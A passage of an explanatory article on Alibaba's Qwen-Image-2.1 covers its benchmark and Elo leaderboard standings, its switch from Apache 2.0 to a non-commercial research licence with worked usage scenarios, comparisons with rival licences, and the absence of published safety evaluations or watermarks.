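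Prompt rewriting does not fully explain the results. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 tied on tasks with several input pictures, where rewriting should also have helped 2.0. Perhaps 2.1 handles several pictures better, which offset that advantage, but 78 tasks are too few to tell.

### Ordinary edits

For *MoI-Bench*, Feng, Rao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 people about editing pictures on their phones. Respondents most often wanted to retouch portraits, remove objects, restore photos and edit text.

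For edits like these, the gap between open-weight and closed models can be much smaller. The benchmark in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, by researchers at Tencent and several universities, has 2,740 cases with detailed instructions that spell out the changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro works through a checklist for each case and gives scores from 0 to 5. The benchmark includes Qwen-Image-3.0 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 but not 2.1, so the older editing model has to serve as a rough guide:

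| Test | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one picture, out of 5 | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Editing pictures with a lot of text, out of 5 | 3.43 | 4.13 |
| Combining two to four pictures, out of 5 | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| RISEBench++, tasks solved | 17.1% | 47.8% |

The older Qwen model is only half a point behind on single pictures. Qwen-Image-2.1 is level with that model on RISEBench++, so it may also be much better at ordinary edits than its 16% suggests.

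Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because an edit can have a high average score despite a mistake that would fail it on an all-or-nothing test. Of the single-picture edits by GPT-Image-2 that scored at least 4, 49% still failed badly on at least one checklist item. Someone who asks for five changes may therefore get only four of them in a picture with a high score.

### How votes become ratings

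On public leaderboards, people judge the images. Visitors to Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* compare two edits of the same picture, made from the same instruction, and pick the better one without knowing which models made them. The company's image generation leaderboard also uses blind votes.

The votes become ratings through the Elo system, which chess players have long used. On the usual scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

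P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In the simplest version, each vote moves the ratings a little:

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose K is 16 and a model has an expected share of 37.5%. A win then adds 10 points to its rating and a loss takes away 6. If it wins 37.5% of the votes, the gains and losses cancel out. A leaderboard can also calculate all the ratings together from all the votes, so their order doesn't matter.

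Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from different leaderboards or dates can't be compared. GPT Image 2 once led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1339 points, but by late September 2026 it was third with 1171. FLUX.2 [dev] has exactly 1000 points with no margin of error on the September leaderboard, which suggests that it is now the scale's fixed reference point.

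### Votes on generated pictures

On 29 September 2026, nine days after its release, Qwen-Image-2.1 had 1035 points on the leaderboard for generation, plus or minus 10, from 5,213 samples. Artificial Analysis ranked it 18th, with a plausible range from 17th to 24th. The last column below assumes the usual Elo scale:

| Place | Model | Open weights | Rating | Expected share of votes for Qwen-Image-2.1 |
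|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | No | 1195 | 28% |
| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | No | 1124 | 37% |
| 16 | Qwen-Image-3.0 | No | 1076 | 44% |
| 18 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Yes | 1035 | – |
| 20 | Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | No | 1029 | 51% |
| 35 | Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Yes | 1011 | 53% |
| 41 | FLUX.2 [dev] | Yes | 1000 | 55% |
| 47 | HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | Yes | 994 | 56% |
| 105 | Qwen Image (2025) | Yes | 888 | 70% |

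Google's Nano Banana 2 leads Qwen's model by 89 points, so voters should prefer its picture about 63 times in 100 and Qwen's about 37. With the margins of error, Google's share could be between about 61 and 64, so its lead is clear.

Qwen-Image-2.1 ranks first among open-weight models, 24 points ahead of the next one. That lead is larger than chance would explain, but it means winning only 53 of every 100 votes between the two. The improvement over the first Qwen-Image is much larger, even though the older generator has almost three times as many parameters.

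### Votes on edits

Artificial Analysis added 2.1 to its editing leaderboard at around the same time. Three OpenAI models and two Microsoft models held the top five places, with ratings from 1181 to 1122, so 2.1 ranked below them. Before 2.1 arrived, HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct led the open-weight models with 1223 points on an older scale, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 had 1162. At those ratings, the older Qwen model would have won about 41% of votes against HunyuanImage. The two were in the same order on RISEBench++.

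The best-known rival leaderboard is Arena, formerly LMArena. By 26 March 2026, six months before 2.1 came out, it had collected 24.8 million votes on edits of single images (Arena, 2026). A Tencent model under a community licence ranked tenth, 91 points behind the leader, an OpenAI model. At that gap, the Tencent model would have won about 37% of votes between the two. It is unclear where 2.1 stands on Arena.

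### Agreement with Alibaba's benchmark

The votes on generated pictures contradict Alibaba's claim that 2.1 beats Nano Banana 2. Alibaba's benchmark ranks other companies' models almost exactly as voters do, so a general mismatch between the benchmark and public taste can't explain the contradiction. Fourteen models in Alibaba's May results also appear on the September leaderboard under clearly matching names, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.99 for Chinese prompts and 0.98 for English ones.

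Version 2.1 doesn't fit this pattern. The three models that scored 59 to 60 points in May have ratings from 1100 to 1124, and Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, which scored about 58, has 1029. Voters rated 2.1 at 1035, about level with 2.0 Pro. If it really scored around 60, its rating should be much higher.

Prompt rewriting could again be the reason, if Alibaba used it for the benchmark and Artificial Analysis ran the plain model. Qwen may instead have trained 2.1 to score well with the benchmark's judge. The prompts also differ, and a model that is strong in posters and Chinese text gains less if few voters see such pictures. Without Alibaba's detailed scores for 2.1, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

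Voters may not check every detail before they choose an image. *GenOlympiad*, which tests the first Qwen-Image but not 2.1, has 801 prompts with exact requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. A program counts the dice and adds up the numbers. Nano Banana Pro came first among the image models on this test, well ahead of GPT-Image-2.5, but voters ranked it only 11th and put GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first. A high rating from voters is therefore better evidence of how good 2.1's pictures look than of whether its diagrams have the right number of parts.

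## The change of licence

Voters ranked Qwen-Image-2.1 first among open-weight image models, but most businesses can't use it without Alibaba's permission. Alibaba released its 2025 image models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. It released 2.1 and Turbo under the Qwen Research License, which allows only non-commercial use. Cornelißen found the change in one line of the model page's settings, `license_name: qwen-research`, and called it the real news about the release.

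### Clause by clause

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and pass on a model, whether or not they charge for it. They must give credit and include the licence text, as VentureBeat's *Qwen Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator* explained when the first model came out. The video company PixVerse, for example, lists Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 among the models it uses and reproduces the licence on the same page.

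Section 2 of the licence for 2.1 allows people to use, copy, share and change the model "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". Anyone with a commercial purpose has to request a separate licence by e-mail from Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory. There appears to be no public price list.

An earlier version of the licence, which Alibaba Cloud wrote for its language models, defines "non-commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only", which excludes other uses that don't make money. That version dates from 19 September 2024, according to Ollama's *qwen2.5:3b*, and a 2023 predecessor has the same definition. If it still applies, someone who makes birthday cards for relatives with 2.1 is breaking the licence. Alibaba is unlikely to pursue them, but a charity or a town council would have to take the definition more seriously.

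Other clauses of the 2024 text appear in *Update LICENSE*, a revision by the Hugging Face user jklj077. Alibaba may have changed some of them for 2.1. For instance, the 2024 text names Alibaba Cloud as the owner, but requests for 2.1 go to the Tongyi Laboratory. The copy that comes with the model is the one to check for a particular clause.

| Subject | Apache 2.0 | Qwen Research License (2024 text, except for permitted use) |
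|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any, including commercial | Non-commercial only |
| Changed versions | Their makers may add different terms | Their makers own the changes if they comply with the licence |
| Uses the text doesn't mention | Covered by the general permission | Need a separate licence |
| Lawsuits | A user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent licence | A user who sues over any right that the model or its output infringes loses all permissions |
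| Trademarks | No general right to use the names | No general right to use the names |
| Safety and defects | No warranty | No warranty, and no responsibility for the safety of the model or its output |
| Disputes | No country or court specified | Chinese law, courts in Hangzhou |

The clause on lawsuits could affect artists. Suppose an illustrator uses the model for research and finds that it reproduces one of their drawings. If they sue Alibaba or anyone else over this, their permission to use the model ends the day they file. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit would not end their permission.

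Under the 2024 research licence, users have to ask Alibaba about any use the text doesn't mention, which settles many doubtful cases in the company's favour. Apache 2.0 grants broad permission, so a user can usually go ahead unless a condition forbids it.

It is less clear how far companies can enforce such licences. Courts have hardly tested whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates during training. But the research licence is also written as an agreement, so Alibaba could try to sue for breach of contract even if copyright did not apply.

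### A university lab

A lab that measures how much a face changes over ten successive edits is doing research, so it can use 2.1 without asking permission. It can also publish its results with sample pictures, and train the model further to reduce those changes.

If the lab then releases the improved model, it can't give others permission for commercial use. The developer group MadeAgents built a language model on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has the research licence, and mistakenly published it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. When Nekuromento asked in *Model license* whether this conflicted with the original terms, MadeAgents agreed that it did and corrected the licence label.

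Work for a sponsor is harder to judge. If a furniture company pays the lab to develop a feature for its shop, the work is research but its purpose is at least partly commercial, so the lab should ask Alibaba first. The university's press office would also need permission to make a flyer with 2.1, since a flyer is neither research nor evaluation.

### A freelancer who sells posters

A freelancer might argue that the licence restricts the model and not the pictures made with it. The 2024 text gives this some support, because it defines the "Materials" as Qwen and its documentation and mentions output separately. A finished poster therefore doesn't seem to be part of the Materials.

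The argument fails because the freelancer has to run the model to make the poster, and running it to produce something for sale is commercial use. They therefore need a licence before they generate the poster, even if Alibaba has no claim to the picture.

The German company Black Forest Labs makes an exception for pictures generated with its FLUX.1 [dev] model. The licence, reproduced in *Hyper-SD / LICENSE.md*, lets users sell them but not use them to train a competing model. No similar exception is known in the licence for Qwen-Image-2.1.

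The freelancer can still make a few trial posters to decide whether a commercial licence is worth getting, because that is evaluation. Selling one of them later would be risky. It would be safer to remake it with a model that allows sales, such as Qwen-Image-2512. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* describes that model as free for commercial use, even by large enterprises.

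### A company that fine-tunes the model for its shop

Suppose a furniture shop trains a LoRA on its product photos so that customers can see a sofa in a picture of their own living room. The feature is free, but its purpose is to sell sofas, so both the training and the feature need a commercial licence.

Under the 2024 text, the shop owns its changes as long as it complies with the licence. That is of little use here, because a LoRA works only with the original model, which the shop may not use commercially. An internal trial comparing 2.1 with other models would probably count as evaluation, but the shop would need a commercial licence before letting customers use the feature.

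Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 is under Apache 2.0, so the shop could train and run its own version and keep the new weights secret. It should choose between the two models before training, since a LoRA trained for one won't work with the other. The older model did badly with five or more reference images, so a shop that wants to furnish whole rooms may have a reason to pay for 2.1.

The shop would not avoid the problem by using 2.1 to make training pictures for a model with a freer licence. Making those pictures for a commercial product is already commercial use of 2.1.

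A lab that trains another model on 2.1's pictures may also have to credit Qwen. In *Question*, misdelivery quotes a related licence for Qwen's larger language models. That licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Qwen's output to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the model's documentation. It is unclear whether the licence for 2.1 has the same rule.

### Quantized copies, code and paid access

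The research licence also applies to quantized copies. Unsloth and Qwen label their downloads `qwen-research`, as does abenzerps for the quantized Turbo files. Mislabelling a copy as Apache 2.0 would not make commercial use legal, because the uploader can't grant rights they don't have.

The code that runs a model can have a different licence from the weights. In *Licensing of Qwen2.5-VL*, goodev asked about an earlier Qwen model whose weights had the research licence while its code repository was under Apache 2.0. In such a case, a company may use the code in its product but not the weights.

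Alibaba's paid service for Turbo and Pro is another way to use the models commercially. Customers send prompts and receive pictures but never get the weights, so the service's terms apply instead of the research licence. This could suit the freelancer, who needs only finished posters. It would suit the furniture shop only if the service can run a customer's own LoRA or produces good enough pictures without one.

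### Why "open source" is disputed

TechNode described 2.1 as an "open-source image model", while Martindale called it "open-weight". The second term is more accurate.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that reviews software licences, defines open source by ten criteria. Under the sixth, a licence must not restrict the use of a program in a particular field, such as business. Apache 2.0 meets the definition, and the OSAI Index (2025), which rates the openness of AI models, lists it as approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Qwen Research License does not meet the definition because it excludes commercial use.

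The organization published a separate definition for AI systems in October 2024. It requires that people can use, study, change and share a system for any purpose without asking permission, and Qwen-Image-2.1 does not meet this requirement. The definition also requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

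The first Qwen-Image meets the licence requirement but probably not the data requirement, because Qwen described its billions of training pictures mainly by category. Very few image models are open source by this strict standard, which may be why many people use the term for any model they can download. The difference matters little to researchers, who can study 2.1 freely. But a business owner who reads that Alibaba has "open-sourced" 2.1 could easily conclude that it is free to use.

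The wording can also have legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act spares developers of certain open-source models some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence of another open-weight Qwen model may not qualify for this exemption. A licence that excludes commercial use would be even less likely to qualify.

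### The models Alibaba kept closed

Compared with the models of 2025, 2.1 is less open. Compared with the two numbered releases before it, it is more open, because nobody outside Alibaba could download those at all:

| Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, Edit, Edit-2509, Edit-2511, Layered and 2512 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.0 Pro | Withheld | None for download |
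| Qwen-Image-3.0 | Withheld | None for download |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 and 2.1-Turbo | Public | Qwen Research License |

When version 2.0 came out in February 2026, The Decoder reported that most users expected its weights to be released under Apache 2.0, as the first model's were. In August, invideo's *Qwen Image Explained* (2026) still listed version 2.0 as available only through Alibaba's service. Alibaba eventually released the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model for generating and editing images, but this was version 2.1, and its licence was not Apache 2.0.

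Alibaba still releases some models under Apache 2.0. In August 2026 it used that licence for Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, but gave the much larger Qwen3.8-Max a licence with a revenue limit of $50 million, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Earlier that month, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) had mentioned a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. In November the company did not release the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

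For small businesses, the image model's terms are stricter than those of Qwen3.8-Max. A two-person studio with revenue far below $50 million still needs permission to use Qwen-Image-2.1 for a client.

### How rivals license their models

Restrictions on commercial use are common among rival image models. The first four rows below are based on invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026). The company sells a service that runs such models, so it benefits when readers find licences complicated. The row on Tencent comes from ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, and the last row comes from Stability AI's licence.

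| Model | Commercial use |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, Z-Image | Allowed under Apache 2.0 |
| Krea K2 | Apparently allowed, but invideo advises checking |
| FLUX.2 [dev], FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Users may sell pictures but not offer the model commercially |
| Ideogram 4 | Not allowed with the downloadable weights, although the code is under Apache 2.0 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | The licence doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and has an acceptable use policy |
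| Models under Stability AI's 2024 community licence | Allowed after registration, up to $1 million in annual revenue |

The licences for Qwen-Image-2.1 and Ideogram are among the strictest in this group. For a user in Berlin, though, HunyuanImage's is stricter still, because it gives them no rights, even for research.

People who want to sell pictures may lose little by choosing another model. Voters only slightly preferred 2.1's pictures to those of FLUX.2 [dev], and such a small advantage will rarely justify negotiating a licence for posters. 2.1 may be harder to replace for transparent images or edits with ten reference images.

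Non-commercial licences are also spreading to other kinds of model. The *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (ScanCode LicenseDB, 2026) requires written authorization for commercial use of M2.7, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

### Reactions and possible motives

Cornelißen described 2.1 as a strong image model that people aren't allowed to use, and expected many teams to stay with the weaker Apache-licensed versions. In France, *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* also reported that observers had noticed the Apache 2.0 licence was gone.

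Part of the disappointment comes from Qwen's earlier reputation. In 2025, a user complained about the "predatory" licence of Tencent's Hunyuan models and wondered why anyone would choose them when Qwen-Image was "completely open" (CyborgPaloma, in *License...?*). With 2.1, Alibaba gave up that advantage. These are individual comments, and there appears to be no survey of how many users object or have stayed with an older model.

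Alibaba does not appear to have explained the change, so any motive is a guess, but the most plausible one is money. A 7-billion-parameter generator is cheap to run, and under Apache 2.0 any hosting company could have sold access to 2.1 without paying Alibaba. The research licence prevents this, and Alibaba opened its own paid service three weeks after the release.

Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) suggested a similar motive for the licence of Qwen3.8-Max, a language model. It called the licence a "platform play", meant to protect Alibaba's income from companies that would compete with its services. The analysis came out before Qwen-Image-2.1 and concerns a licence with different terms, so it is only indirect evidence.

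Black Forest Labs was already running this kind of business in 2024, when the software developer Willison described its three levels: a small, fast model under Apache 2.0, a better one with weights for non-commercial use, and the best one available only as a paid service. Alibaba's range now looks much the same, with 2.1 in the middle and probably 2.1 Pro at the top. But Alibaba's Apache image models all date from 2025, so the free level will fall further behind unless Alibaba adds a newer model.

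### Published safeguards

Qwen does not appear to have published a safety evaluation, a list of forbidden uses or a watermark for 2.1. The contents list on Unsloth's page for the model includes installation, editing, sample pictures and the licence, but has no heading for any of the three. The Turbo page's section on capabilities covers portraits, poses, transparency and posters.

A safety evaluation would be useful because 2.1 is designed to preserve the faces of real people. It could measure, for example, how often the model follows requests to turn a supplied portrait into a sexual image or to place a politician at a crime scene. The safety criterion in Alibaba's benchmark doesn't cover such edits.

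The training data may offer some protection. Qwen removed sexual content before training version 2.0 and may have done the same for 2.1. This makes sexual images harder to produce but doesn't rule them out, since anyone with the weights can train the model further to make them.

A watermark would have the same weakness. If the program adds an invisible mark after the VAE decodes the picture, a user can delete the code that adds it. Developers can instead train the VAE to put the mark into every picture it decodes, which leaves no separate step to delete, but users can retrain the VAE or replace it with a compatible one. Alibaba has more control over its paid service, where it can check prompts and mark pictures before customers receive them.

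The licence offers little additional protection. Its ban on commercial use applies to harmful and harmless products alike, from fake nude pictures to birthday cards. Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, by contrast, has a separate policy on acceptable use. In the 2024 version of its research licence, Alibaba accepts no responsibility for the safety of the model or its output, which leaves the people who run it to add their own checks.
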